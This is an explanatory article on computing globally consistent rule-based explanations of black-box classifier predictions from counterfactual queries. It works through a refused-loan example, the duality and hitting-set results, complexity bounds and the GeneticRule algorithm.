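# Computing rule-based explanations of classifier predictions with counterfactual queries

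## What do a rule and a counterfactual each say about a prediction?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. A rule-based explanation of a prediction is a short list of conditions under which the classifier always gives that prediction. Finding such a list is hard because it must hold for every input the classifier could receive, and most of these have never been recorded. To address this, *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) proposes algorithms that build rules from counterfactuals, which are inputs that get a different prediction from the one being explained. Several existing programs can find counterfactuals efficiently.

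The classifier is a black box, so one can submit any input and see the prediction but cannot inspect the code or learned parameters. An input, called an instance, has one value for each of n features, such as age or income. Each feature has a domain, the ordered set of values it can take. The classifier C maps every instance x to a score C(x) between 0 and 1. Geng and colleagues treat a score of at most 0.5 as the bad outcome and a higher score as the good one. The explanations are local, meaning that each concerns a single prediction rather than the whole classifier.

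### One refused application

In an example from the same paper, a bank refuses a loan to a customer aged 50 with four open accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000. The paper leaves the classifier itself unspecified. It helps to have one for checking the definitions below, and a classifier that fits the example refuses an applicant in exactly two cases:

- age at most 50, four or more open accounts, income at most 500;
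- age at most 50, exactly four open accounts, debt at least 10,000.

The customer falls under both. She cannot see this list, and neither can the software that produces her explanation.

One counterfactual explanation for her is that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been 600 and her debt 2,000. It would also have approved the loan with five accounts and an income of 900, or with three accounts and nothing else changed. Here, any instance with a different prediction counts as a counterfactual, however far it is from the explained instance. Programs that produce counterfactuals for customers instead rank candidates by their distance from the explained instance and discard implausible ones, such as those that change a person's gender or lower their age.

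A rule that explains the same refusal is that the bank refuses everyone aged 50 or under who has at least four open accounts and an income of at most 500.

A counterfactual is a claim that some instance gets a different prediction, and running the classifier on that instance is enough to check it. A rule is a claim that every instance meeting its conditions gets the same prediction. Proving a rule by testing cases requires testing every such instance, but a single exception refutes it. That exception is itself a counterfactual, which is why an algorithm can use one kind of explanation to find the other.

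### Conditions and requirements

A condition requires one feature to be either at most or at least the value it has in the instance being explained. The customer above has an income of 500, so "income at most 500" is a condition and "income at most 550" is not. Equality takes two conditions, so "exactly four accounts" is expressed as "at least four accounts" and "at most four accounts". A rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, and with n features it has between 0 and 2n conditions.

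Restricting the thresholds to the instance's own values never makes a rule longer, as Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) proved in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. A rule can be seen as a box in the space of features, open on some sides, that contains the explained instance and no instance with the other prediction. Moving a wall inward until it touches the explained instance adds no wall, and the smaller box still excludes every instance with the other prediction. Finding a short rule then only requires choosing which walls to include. The restriction does lower coverage, the share of instances that satisfy the rule, since "income at most 550" includes more people than "income at most 500".

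Rudin and Shaposhnik set three requirements for a rule that explains a prediction: relevance, global consistency and interpretability. A rule is relevant if the instance being explained satisfies it, and globally consistent if every instance that satisfies it gets the same prediction as that instance. For rules, interpretability mostly means having few conditions. A rule whose thresholds are the instance's own values is automatically relevant, so the remaining task is to reconcile global consistency with interpretability.

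Consistency alone is easy to achieve. For the customer, the rule with all 2n conditions requires an age of exactly 50, exactly four accounts, an income of exactly 500 and a debt of exactly 10,000. Such a rule is globally consistent for any classifier, because only instances identical to the explained one satisfy it, and a classifier gives identical inputs the same prediction. But it is useless as an explanation, because she learns only that the bank refuses everyone exactly like her. The rule with no conditions covers everybody, so it is consistent only if the bank refuses everybody. Adding a condition never makes a consistent rule inconsistent, because it can only narrow the set of instances the rule covers, but removing one may.

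### Three standards of validity

Authors disagree about what "every instance" means in the second requirement. For Geng and colleagues it means every combination of values in the domains. Rudin and Shaposhnik, despite the title of their paper, mean every observation in a dataset, so that no past case can contradict the explanation. The abstract of the journal version, which Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) published under the same title, makes the scope explicit: the agreement is with predictions "on past data". Anchors, a widely used program that tests rules on random samples, works to a looser standard again. It helps to keep three names apart:

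- A rule is globally consistent when every possible instance that satisfies it gets the explained prediction.
- A rule is data-consistent when every recorded instance that satisfies it gets the explained prediction.
- The precision of a rule is the share of the instances satisfying it that get the explained prediction, under a stated distribution or sample. A high-precision rule is one that clears a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

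A globally consistent rule is also data-consistent, provided the recorded predictions come from the same classifier, and its precision is 100% under any distribution. But a data-consistent or highly precise rule may not be globally consistent. Geng and colleagues give the example of Alice, a loan applicant with ten open accounts, and the candidate rule that anyone with ten open accounts is refused. If the bank's records include only a few customers with ten accounts, all of them refused, the rule is data-consistent. A customer with ten accounts and a far higher income who isn't in the records might still get the loan. If a rule's precision is 95%, one in twenty of the people it covers gets the opposite decision, and the precision depends on the distribution from which the instances are drawn. Even 100% precision on a sample shows only that the sample contained no exceptions.

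The weaker standards exist because checking the strong one takes a lot of computation. Four features with a hundred values each give a hundred million possible instances, and each additional feature of that size multiplies the number by a hundred. Checking data consistency requires only the table of recorded predictions and no further access to the classifier.

Another objection, this time in principle, is that global consistency requires a rule to hold even for combinations of values that cannot occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. An exception among these disqualifies a rule that holds for every real person. For this reason, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of methods that explain classifiers by automated reasoning, lists constraints on the possible inputs among the topics under study.

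### Irreducible rules and smallest rules

A consistent rule is irreducible if dropping any one of its conditions makes it inconsistent. It is a smallest rule if no consistent rule has fewer conditions. Every smallest rule is irreducible, but an irreducible rule need not be smallest, as the customer's case shows:

- age at most 50, accounts at least 4, income at most 500: three conditions, irreducible and smallest;
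- age at most 50, accounts exactly 4, debt at least 10,000: four conditions, irreducible but not smallest.

No condition can be dropped from the second rule. Without the debt condition, it would cover the applicant with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000, who gets the loan, and each of the other conditions also excludes an approved applicant that the rest do not. No rule with only two conditions would work either. Any rule needs the age condition, because a 51-year-old who otherwise matches the customer gets the loan, and it needs "accounts at least 4", because an applicant who differs from the customer only in having three accounts also gets the loan. A rule with just those two conditions would still cover the approved applicant with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000, so at least one more is necessary.

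A consistent rule stays consistent when conditions are added, so testing whether it is irreducible takes only one check per condition. Whether it is the smallest consistent rule depends on all the alternatives.

Researchers in the logical tradition use the terms "abductive explanation" and "contrastive explanation" for these ideas. In Marques-Silva's survey, an abductive explanation answers the question "Why?". For an instance v, it is a set X of features such that every instance that agrees with v on all features in X gets the same prediction as v, and no proper subset of X has this property. In the terms used here, it is an irreducible rule whose conditions are equalities. A contrastive explanation answers "Why not?". It is a set Y of features such that some instance agrees with v on every feature outside Y but gets a different prediction, and no proper subset of Y has this property.

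The refused customer has two abductive explanations, {age, accounts, income} and {age, accounts, debt}, and three contrastive ones, {age}, {accounts} and {income, debt}. Both abductive explanations have three features, but the corresponding rules above have three and four conditions, so which rule is smallest depends on the kind of condition allowed. Marques-Silva restricts the definitions to equalities for simplicity and notes that other conditions are possible.

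Such explanations can be useful even for classifiers that people can read. In one of the survey's examples, a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards reaches its prediction after five tests, but the results of two of them are enough to guarantee that prediction.

A contrastive explanation names the features to change, and a counterfactual also gives their new values. The literature uses the word "counterfactual" in more than one sense. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) derived five types from a set of formal axioms. Some are necessary reasons, which identify the part of an instance without which the decision would have been different. Others are sufficient reasons, for example that an applicant with an income of $20,000 would have qualified with $35,000. Amgoud and Cooper found that nearly all existing programs produce only one type, a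 local form of the sufficient reason.

### The case for rules in high-stakes decisions

Geng and colleagues describe counterfactuals as prescriptive and rules as descriptive, and they argue that counterfactuals can mislead people. In their example, an insurer refuses Bob life insurance, and he learns that he would get it if he gave up smoking. His friend Charlie smokes and has a policy, so Bob concludes that the insurer has treated him unfairly. If he had instead learned the rule that the insurer refuses everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of 140 or more, he would have no advice to act on, but he would see how his case can differ from Charlie's.

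Rudin and Shaposhnik reach a similar conclusion from a different problem. They imagine a bank that refuses one customer credit, explaining that their credit history is ten years or less, but gives credit to another customer whose history is also ten years or less. They argue that such contradictions can erode trust in the system over time. As evidence of industry demand, they cite a 2018 public challenge in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked for rule-based explanations, though it did not require them to be consistent with the model.

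The complaint about the bank's explanation is more damaging than the one about Bob's counterfactual. Read as a rule, the bank's explanation is false, and the obvious remedy is a consistent rule. Bob's counterfactual, that he would get the policy if he stopped smoking, is true despite Charlie's case. The objection to counterfactuals is therefore about how people will perceive a true statement, and supporting it requires evidence from people.

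Rules can also be misread as advice. The refused customer might see "income at most 500" and raise her income to 600. The first rule would no longer apply to her, but the bank would still refuse her under the second. Only a counterfactual gives her a change that is certain to work, provided the classifier stays the same.

A globally consistent rule establishes that everyone who meets its conditions gets the same prediction. This doesn't make the decision fair, although Geng and colleagues write that the rule assures the customer of its fairness. The customer's rule includes "age at most 50", and a 51-year-old with the same accounts, income and debt gets the loan. The customer may have good grounds to object to this criterion even though the bank applies it without exception, and the rule gives her the means to do so.

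A rule also gives more assurance when it covers more people. The rule with all 2n conditions guarantees uniform treatment too, but only among people who are identical in every feature. This is one reason Rudin and Shaposhnik look for rules with large support, which is the number of recorded observations that satisfy the rule. A statement that all 500 people with less than five years of credit history were predicted to default gives more assurance than the same statement about three people.

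They caution that a statement of this kind is true whether or not the model uses credit history. In criminal-justice data, for example, race correlates with age and criminal history, so a rule about race can match the predictions of a model that never receives race as an input. The caution applies to data-consistent rules but not to irreducible rules that are globally consistent. Dropping a condition from such a rule lets in some instance that fails only that condition and gets the good outcome. Changing the tested feature to the explained instance's value produces a new instance that satisfies the whole rule and gets the bad outcome. The two instances differ only in that feature but get different predictions, so the classifier must depend on it.

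### Evidence from users

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) provides the closest comparison of the two kinds of explanation. The study divided 288 participants among six conditions and had each decide eight loan requests. One group saw rules from Anchors with a precision threshold of 95%, and another saw three counterfactuals per request. No kind of explanation made the decisions more accurate at the preset significance level. An exploratory analysis afterwards found higher accuracy with counterfactuals, although participants rated these harder to understand than charts of each feature's contribution. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that they were hard to follow or lacked reasoning. The participants played the lender, so the study does not show how a refused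 applicant like Bob would react.

Two other experiments compared counterfactuals with plain "because" sentences, which cite a cause without any guarantee about other cases. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 volunteers learn to predict the output of a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Volunteers shown counterfactuals predicted new cases better than those shown no explanation. They predicted no better than those shown causes, but reported more satisfaction and trust.

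Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people examples of puzzling behaviour by automated devices in homes and offices, and found no strong overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. Participants preferred causal explanations for their wording and when time was short, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what the device was doing.

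## How do counterfactuals determine which rules are valid?

The bank refuses the customer from the earlier example (age 50, four accounts, income 500, debt 10,000) but approves an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Any rule whose conditions this second applicant satisfies is false, so every valid (globally consistent) rule must contain a condition that excludes that applicant. Only two of the available conditions do so, and this one counterfactual therefore shows that every valid rule must include "income at most 500", "debt at least 10,000", or both.

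### The lemma and the duality theorem

Geng and colleagues first prove a lemma that a globally consistent rule is false on every counterfactual. If a counterfactual satisfied the rule, global consistency would require it to get the prediction being explained, but a counterfactual by definition gets a different one.

A rule is false on an instance when the instance violates at least one of its conditions. Geng and colleagues define the dual of an instance as the set of conditions it violates, out of the 2n conditions (two per feature) that are true of the explained instance. If the instance has a higher value for a feature than the explained instance, its dual includes the "at most" condition for that feature, and if it has a lower value, the "at least" condition. If the values are equal, the dual includes neither.

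The duals of four approved applicants are as follows. Each applicant matches the refused customer except where stated.

| Approved applicant | Dual |
|---|---|
| age 51 | age at most 50 |
| three accounts | accounts at least 4 |
| five accounts, income 900 | accounts at most 4; income at most 500 |
| income 600, debt 2,000 | income at most 500; debt at least 10,000 |

The dual of a counterfactual has at least one condition, because an instance identical to the explained one would get the same prediction. It has at most n conditions, because a feature's value in the counterfactual cannot be both above and below its value in the explained instance. The conditions in a dual are alternatives, so a valid rule needs to include only one of them, although all of the rule's own conditions must hold for it to apply.

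The duality theorem is that every globally consistent rule contains at least one condition from the dual of every counterfactual. To prove it, suppose that a globally consistent rule shares no condition with the dual of some counterfactual. The dual contains every condition that the counterfactual violates, so the counterfactual satisfies every condition in the rule. This contradicts the lemma that no counterfactual satisfies a globally consistent rule.

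A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, so every globally consistent rule is a hitting set for the duals. (Geng and colleagues use the term "set cover".) It follows that the dual of any counterfactual shares an element with every globally consistent rule. A change can therefore get the customer the loan only if it breaks a condition in each of the two irreducible rules that apply to her, which is why raising her income to 600 is not enough.

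### Why the list of counterfactuals must be complete

The theorem gives a necessary condition. A rule may hit the dual of every counterfactual found so far and still be false because of one that nobody has found.

If the list of counterfactuals is complete, the condition is also sufficient. Suppose a rule hits every dual but is not globally consistent. Then some instance satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. This instance is a counterfactual, so it is on the list, and the rule contains a condition from its dual. But the instance violates every condition in its own dual, so it cannot satisfy the rule.

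The globally consistent rules are therefore exactly the hitting sets for the complete collection of duals. So the irreducible rules are the minimal hitting sets, from which no element can be dropped, and the smallest rules are the hitting sets with the fewest elements.

For the refused customer, the four applicants in the table give the same valid rules as the complete list. Two of their duals have a single member each, so every valid rule must contain "age at most 50" and "accounts at least 4". "Income at most 500" belongs to both of the remaining duals. A rule without it needs "accounts at most 4" for one and "debt at least 10,000" for the other. The customer therefore has two irreducible rules, one with three conditions and one with four.

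The bank approves many other applicants, but they add no requirements. For example, the dual of a 60-year-old with two accounts contains "age at most 50", which every valid rule already includes. In general, a dual that contains another dual can be ignored, and for this classifier every dual contains one of the four in the table. Four features give eight possible conditions and so 256 candidate rules. The four applicants eliminate 216 of them, and the other 40 are all valid.

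Geng and colleagues use algorithms that build up a rule one query at a time. In principle, one could explain any prediction by listing all the counterfactuals and computing the minimal hitting sets of their duals, but the researchers reject this method because programs that search for counterfactuals rarely return the complete list.

### An example with sixteen inputs

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) gives an example small enough to check in full. It has four binary features, so there are sixteen possible inputs, written as strings such as 1011. The output is 1 when feature 2 is 1 and at least one of features 1 and 4 is 1. The output is also 1 for the input 1000, and it is 0 for all other inputs.

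The instance to explain is 1111, with output 1. The nine inputs with output 0 are its counterfactuals:

| Counterfactual | Features changed from 1111 |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0001 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0010 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 0011 | 1, 2 |
| 0100 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 0110 | 1, 4 |
| 1001 | 2, 3 |
| 1010 | 2, 4 |
| 1011 | 2 |

Only {2} and {1, 4} are minimal, since every other set in the table contains one of them. A hitting set must contain feature 2 and either feature 1 or feature 4, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {2, 4}. They correspond to two rules. The output is 1 whenever features 1 and 2 are both 1, and it is also 1 whenever features 2 and 4 are both 1.

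Both rules are valid because every input they cover has output 1. The inputs with features 1 and 2 equal to 1 are 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111, and those with features 2 and 4 equal to 1 are 0101, 0111, 1101 and 1111. Both conditions in each rule are necessary. A rule with only feature 2 would also cover 0100, and a rule with only feature 1 or only feature 4 would also cover 1011, and both of these inputs have output 0.

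Feature 3 is in neither minimal change and in neither rule. More generally, Marques-Silva's survey derives from duality that a feature belongs to some irreducible rule exactly when it belongs to some minimal change. Changing feature 2 alone can change the output, so every valid rule must include it.

When counterfactuals are missing, an invalid rule can look valid, although a valid rule never looks invalid. In the same example, Marques-Silva and colleagues also consider a list of only seven of the sixteen inputs, which includes the counterfactuals 0000, 0010, 0011 and 0110. All four change feature 1, so "feature 1 is 1" looks like a valid rule with a single condition, but the unlisted input 1011 refutes it.

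### Thresholds and equalities

In the example with sixteen inputs, a feature with the value 1 can only go down, so "at least 1" and "equal to 1" are the same condition. When features have more than two values, the two conditions differ and give different results.

The equality version represents a counterfactual by the set of features it changes, but not the direction of each change. The same proofs apply because they use only the fact that a rule fails if any of its conditions fails. They therefore work for any fixed set of conditions that are true of the explained instance. Marques-Silva's survey mentions explanations of decision trees whose conditions require a value to belong to a given set.

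The counterfactuals that matter can differ between the two versions. The approved applicant with five accounts and an income of 900 changes two features, accounts and income. In the equality version, this applicant adds no requirement, because every valid rule must already fix the number of accounts to exclude the applicant with three accounts. In the threshold version, excluding the applicant with three accounts only requires rules to include "accounts at least 4". The applicant with five accounts satisfies that condition and so adds a further requirement. The customer therefore has three minimal changes but four minimal duals.

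Thresholds can also produce more general rules. The equality rule that fixes age, accounts and income covers only people aged 50 with exactly four accounts and an income of 500. Written as thresholds, it has six conditions, three of which are unnecessary. Dropping those three extends the rule to everyone aged 50 or under with at least four accounts and an income of at most 500.

The disadvantage is that there are more possibilities to consider. A counterfactual can raise, lower or keep each feature, so n features give up to 3^n − 1 different duals, compared with 2^n − 1 different sets of changed features. For 34 features, that is about 17 quadrillion compared with 17 billion.

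### Origins in fault diagnosis

The hitting-set relation predates research on explaining classifiers and goes back to Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), which deals with finding faulty components in a system. It starts from a description of how the system should behave and an observation that contradicts it. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observation. The diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, meaning the minimal sets that include at least one component from every conflict.

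*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) applied this result to classifiers. It combines the statement that an input has all the feature values of the explained instance with the contradictory statement that the input's prediction is different. Each feature value corresponds to a component. A minimal set of values that still contradicts the different prediction is an abductive explanation, or irreducible equality rule, and corresponds to a conflict. A minimal set of values whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive explanation and corresponds to a diagnosis. Given these correspondences, it follows immediately from Reiter's results that the explanations of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind.

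The 2022 duality theorem has the same form but uses thresholds instead of equalities. The main practical difference is that Ignatiev and colleagues need the classifier written as logical formulas, while Geng and colleagues only need to run it. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that methods equivalent to theirs for finding minimal changes already existed in fields that analyze data tables, such as rough set theory, which dates from 1982.

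Duality can reveal explanations that are easy to overlook. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skips" for long texts and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "reads" otherwise. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, they give {length, thread} as the only abductive explanation. But the minimal changes that lead to "skips" are {length} and {thread, author}, whose minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. So {length, author} is also a valid explanation, since the tree predicts "reads" for every short text by a known author.

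Many predictions have more than one irreducible rule. Ignatiev and colleagues computed every abductive explanation for every instance in six datasets, using classifiers that combine 50 small decision trees per class. The average number per prediction ranged from 1.8 for data on online loans to 59 for a German credit dataset. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that in the worst case the number grows roughly as 2^n divided by the square root of n, where n is the number of features. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 whenever at least 17 of its 34 binary features are 1, then for the instance with 34 ones, fixing any 17 features guarantees the output. There are more than 2.3 billion ways to choose those 17 features.

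### The cost of checking a rule

Geng and colleagues explain why rules are harder to compute than counterfactuals by counting calls to the classifier. If each of the n features has N possible values, an exhaustive search for a counterfactual that changes only a given set of k features takes N^k calls. Checking a rule that fixes those k features takes N^(n−k) calls, because it requires trying every combination of values for the other features.

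Their largest dataset, of Yelp reviews, has 34 features, and a typical explanation involves ten. The counts are then N^10 for the counterfactual and N^24 for the rule. With ten values per feature and a million calls per second, the first search would take less than three hours and the second about 30 billion years.

A search for a counterfactual can stop as soon as it finds one. In practice, programs try only a few values of each feature and move on to other features if they find nothing. Confirming that a rule is true requires ruling out every counterfactual that would violate it, so a program can't stop early or try only a few values.

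Checking a rule is itself a search for a counterfactual, so duality does not replace a slow computation with a fast one, although this comparison may suggest that it does. Marques-Silva's survey makes this explicit by restating "every instance that satisfies the rule gets this prediction" as the equivalent "no instance that satisfies the rule gets a different one". The N^24 calls in the Yelp example are a counterfactual search over the 24 features that the rule leaves free.

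An algorithm can leave this search to an oracle, a black-box procedure that answers counterfactual queries. A query asks for a counterfactual that satisfies given constraints, such as the conditions of a candidate rule. If the oracle's answers are always correct, one query is enough to determine whether a rule is globally consistent. But the oracle must then do the long search, so duality moves the worst-case computation into the oracle without removing it. Duality does reduce the work on candidate rules, because each counterfactual eliminates every rule that misses its dual.

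Even with a perfect oracle, finding a rule takes more queries than finding a minimal change. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the number of queries needed to find one contrastive explanation grows logarithmically with the number of features. For every known method of finding one abductive explanation, the number grows at least linearly in the worst case.

If nothing else is known about a black box, the worst case is unavoidable. Even if someone has run the classifier on all but one of the instances that satisfy a rule, and all of them got the explained prediction, the remaining instance could still get a different one.

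### Classifiers for which the check is easy

Checking a rule can take far less computation if the classifier is known to be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the prediction. Checking a rule for a low prediction then requires running the classifier only once, on the instance where every feature has the highest value the rule allows. If that instance gets the low prediction, so does every other instance that satisfies the rule.

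With binary features, this makes it possible to find an irreducible rule in n calls by trying to drop each feature in turn. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, asked how many calls are necessary when every instance has a rule that fixes at most k features. For monotone functions, they found a method whose number of calls grows as k⁸ log n. Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, reduced this to k log n, which matches the theoretical minimum.

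Both methods guarantee a rule with at most k features, but it may not be the smallest rule for the instance. Gupta and Manoj proved that finding the smallest can take a number of calls proportional to the number of ways to choose k features from n. For non-monotone functions, Blanc and colleagues proved that even finding a rule with k features can take a number of calls that grows exponentially with k.

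If an algorithm can inspect the inside of the model, it can reason about the model's structure instead of trying inputs. The amount of computation this takes depends on the type of model. Checking whether a rule is valid belongs to the complexity class co-NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where every "no" has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Here the proof is a counterfactual that satisfies the rule. For multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, Bassan and colleagues list the check as co-NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can perform it in polynomial time for all such networks.

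Checking whether a rule is valid can also be hard for classifiers other than neural networks. Marques-Silva's survey gives a short proof for random forests, which are sets of decision trees that decide by majority vote. The proof uses a logical formula made up of m clauses that must all be true. Each clause has a tree that votes 1 when the clause is true, and another m − 1 trees always vote 0. The forest can output 1 only if all m clause trees vote 1, so it outputs 1 for some input exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard example of a hard search problem. For an instance with output 0, the rule with no conditions is valid only if the forest never outputs 1, so checking that rule means solving this problem.

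For a single decision tree, by contrast, the check is easy, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Each leaf corresponds to a set of tests on the features. An algorithm searches the leaves whose prediction differs from the rule's for one whose tests are compatible with the rule. If it finds one, any instance that satisfies both the tests and the rule is a counterfactual. Otherwise, the rule is globally consistent.

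The check is also easy for a perceptron, which adds up weighted feature values and compares the total with a threshold. Each free feature can be set separately to the value that moves the total furthest towards the other prediction.

An efficient validity check makes it easy to find an irreducible rule by starting with all the conditions and trying to remove each in turn. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) confirms that this takes polynomial time for one decision tree. It also proves that finding an irreducible rule is co-NP-hard for decision sets, decision lists and ensembles of trees, even if each tree in the ensemble is small. Decision sets and decision lists consist of if-then rules, so a classifier can be readable and still be hard to explain with a guarantee.

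Finding a smallest rule is harder still. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, because there are exponentially many sets of features to choose from, even though each one is easy to check. For neural networks it belongs to the higher class Σ₂ᵖ. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves membership by guessing a set of features and then checking it with an oracle for co-NP problems. The problem remains easy for perceptrons, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a greedy algorithm that finds a smallest set of features in time proportional to the size of the model. All of these results concern equality rules, where size means the number of features.

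Worst-case results do not predict how long a typical explanation takes. Marques-Silva argues that problems that are intractable in theory are rarely intractable in practice, and notes that modern logic solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. In the experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues, computing all the explanations of one prediction took between 0.1 and 17 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. However, those classifiers were fairly small, and the solver had full access to them. Marques-Silva acknowledges in a survey that existing methods are not efficient for large neural networks.

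Allowing a rule a few exceptions can make the problem harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews results showing that, for a single decision tree, finding an irreducible rule that only needs to reach a given precision is NP-hard, although it takes polynomial time when the rule has to be globally consistent. This is because adding a condition can lower precision. If the bank refuses 95 of the 100 applicants who satisfy a rule, but only five of the ten who also satisfy an extra condition, adding the condition lowers precision from 95% to 50%. Removing conditions one at a time therefore no longer shows whether some smaller set would be enough. The duality theorem does not apply to such rules either, since a single counterfactual is not enough to disqualify them.

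## How is a rule built from counterfactual queries?

A counterfactual that refutes a candidate rule also shows how to repair the rule, because every valid rule must include a condition from the counterfactual's dual. Geng and colleagues start from the empty rule and use this fact to add conditions until the oracle finds no more counterfactuals.

### The query loop

Each round takes a candidate rule R through four steps:

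1. Turn R into a constraint, so that only instances satisfying all its conditions count as answers.
2. Ask the oracle for up to k counterfactuals that satisfy the constraint, where k might be 10. If the oracle finds none, R is globally consistent and needs no more conditions.
3. Form the dual of each counterfactual.
4. Find all the minimal hitting sets of these duals. Adding each one to R gives a new candidate, and every new candidate goes back to step 1.

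The counterfactuals found in step 2 satisfy every condition in R, so their duals contain only conditions that R lacks. Every new candidate is therefore longer than R. There are only 2n conditions, and the rule that includes all of them is always consistent, so the loop has to end.

Programs that search for counterfactuals already accept constraints, usually to give customers advice they can follow. For example, a constraint may require anyone who gains a higher degree to age by at least four years. Geng and colleagues instead use the candidate rule as the constraint. Keeping the usual constraints as well could make the check unsound. If the applicant is 50 and age can only increase, the oracle would never try anyone younger, so it would miss any exception to "age at most 50" among younger people. A constraint that only excludes impossible inputs would be safe, because the resulting rule would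 still hold for every input that can occur.

### Two branches for the refused customer

The 2022 paper's worked example starts with the candidate "age at most 50, accounts at least 4". The loop can reach this candidate from the empty rule in one round if the oracle returns the 51-year-old and the applicant with three accounts. Each of their duals has one condition, so the only minimal hitting set consists of those two conditions.

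The candidate is not yet valid. The oracle finds two approved applicants who satisfy it, one with five accounts and an income of 900, and one with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Their duals have "income at most 500" in common, so this condition is a minimal hitting set by itself. The only other minimal hitting set combines "accounts at most 4" with "debt at least 10,000". The search therefore splits into two branches:

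- age at most 50, accounts at least 4, income at most 500;
- age at most 50, accounts exactly 4, debt at least 10,000.

For the classifier described earlier, these are the customer's two irreducible rules, so neither query returns a counterfactual. The customer receives the first rule because it is shorter.

The number of counterfactuals returned per query affects which candidate rules are generated. Suppose the oracle had returned only the applicant with an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Each of the two conditions in that applicant's dual would then be a minimal hitting set. Adding "income at most 500" gives the valid three-condition rule. Adding "debt at least 10,000" gives a candidate that still covers the approved applicant with five accounts, so it needs another round. In that round, one extension adds "income at most 500" and gives a valid four-condition rule whose debt condition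 is redundant.

The loop can produce many candidates, including valid rules that are not irreducible. An algorithm that uses the loop has to decide which candidates to pursue and when to stop. Geng and colleagues propose two such algorithms, GeneticRuleCF and GreedyRuleCF, and compare them with GeneticRule, a baseline that makes no counterfactual queries.

### GeneticRule

GeneticRule is a genetic algorithm, so it keeps a population of candidate rules, repeatedly creates variations on them, and retains those with the best scores. It starts with all 2n rules that have a single condition. For the refused customer, there are eight, from "age at most 50" to "debt at least 10,000".

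In each round, the algorithm creates new candidates in two ways. Mutation copies a rule and adds one random condition that the rule lacks. With the usual settings, it does this three times for each rule. Crossover pools the conditions of two rules and draws a random selection with one more condition than the longer rule. It does this twice for each pair. For example, crossing {age at most 50, accounts at least 4} with {income at most 500, debt at least 10,000} draws three of the four conditions, and one of the four possible draws is the smallest rule for the customer.

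The algorithm then scores all the candidates, old and new, and keeps the best 50. A population of 50 has 1,225 pairs, so one round can produce 2,450 candidates by crossover, plus 150 by mutation. The algorithm stops and returns the best five rules when all five pass its consistency checks and none of them is new in that round.

The score depends on a rule's length and on its exceptions, which are instances that satisfy the rule but get the other prediction. The algorithm first looks for exceptions among the recorded instances. If there are none, it draws 1,000 random instances from the space of possible inputs and looks for exceptions among those. The outcome puts the rule on one of three levels. If |R| is the number of conditions and L = 0.25 × (1 − |R|/2n), the scores are:

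| Level | Score |
|---|---|
| some records are exceptions | L + 0.25 × (1 − share of records that are exceptions) |
| no records are exceptions, but some samples are | L + 0.25 × (1 − share of samples that are exceptions) + 0.25 |
| no exceptions found | L + 0.75 |

The customer's three-condition rule scores about 0.91 and the four-condition one 0.875.

The coefficients rank every top-level rule above all other rules, because top-level rules score at least 0.75 and no other rule can score that high. But the two lower levels overlap, although Geng and colleagues write that the coefficients always rank a rule above every rule on a lower level. With four features, a one-condition rule with exceptions in 1% of the records scores 0.47, while a six-condition rule on the level above, with no exceptions in the records but exceptions in half the samples, scores 0.44. Within each of these two levels,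 a shorter rule can also score below a longer one if it has more exceptions. With four features, one extra condition lowers the score as much as exceptions in 12.5% of the records.

The overlap only affects which candidates survive to the next round. The random check is a more serious weakness because it determines which rules the algorithm returns. A sampled instance tests a rule only if it satisfies the rule's conditions. If 1% of possible instances satisfy a rule, about ten of the 1,000 samples test it. If 5% of the instances the rule covers are exceptions, they make up 0.05% of all instances, and 1,000 independent draws miss all of them about 61% of the time. The check is also weaker for longer rules, because fewer samples satisfy them. Geng and colleagues therefore promise only that GeneticRule's rules are data-consistent and likely to be globally consistent.

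### GeneticRuleCF

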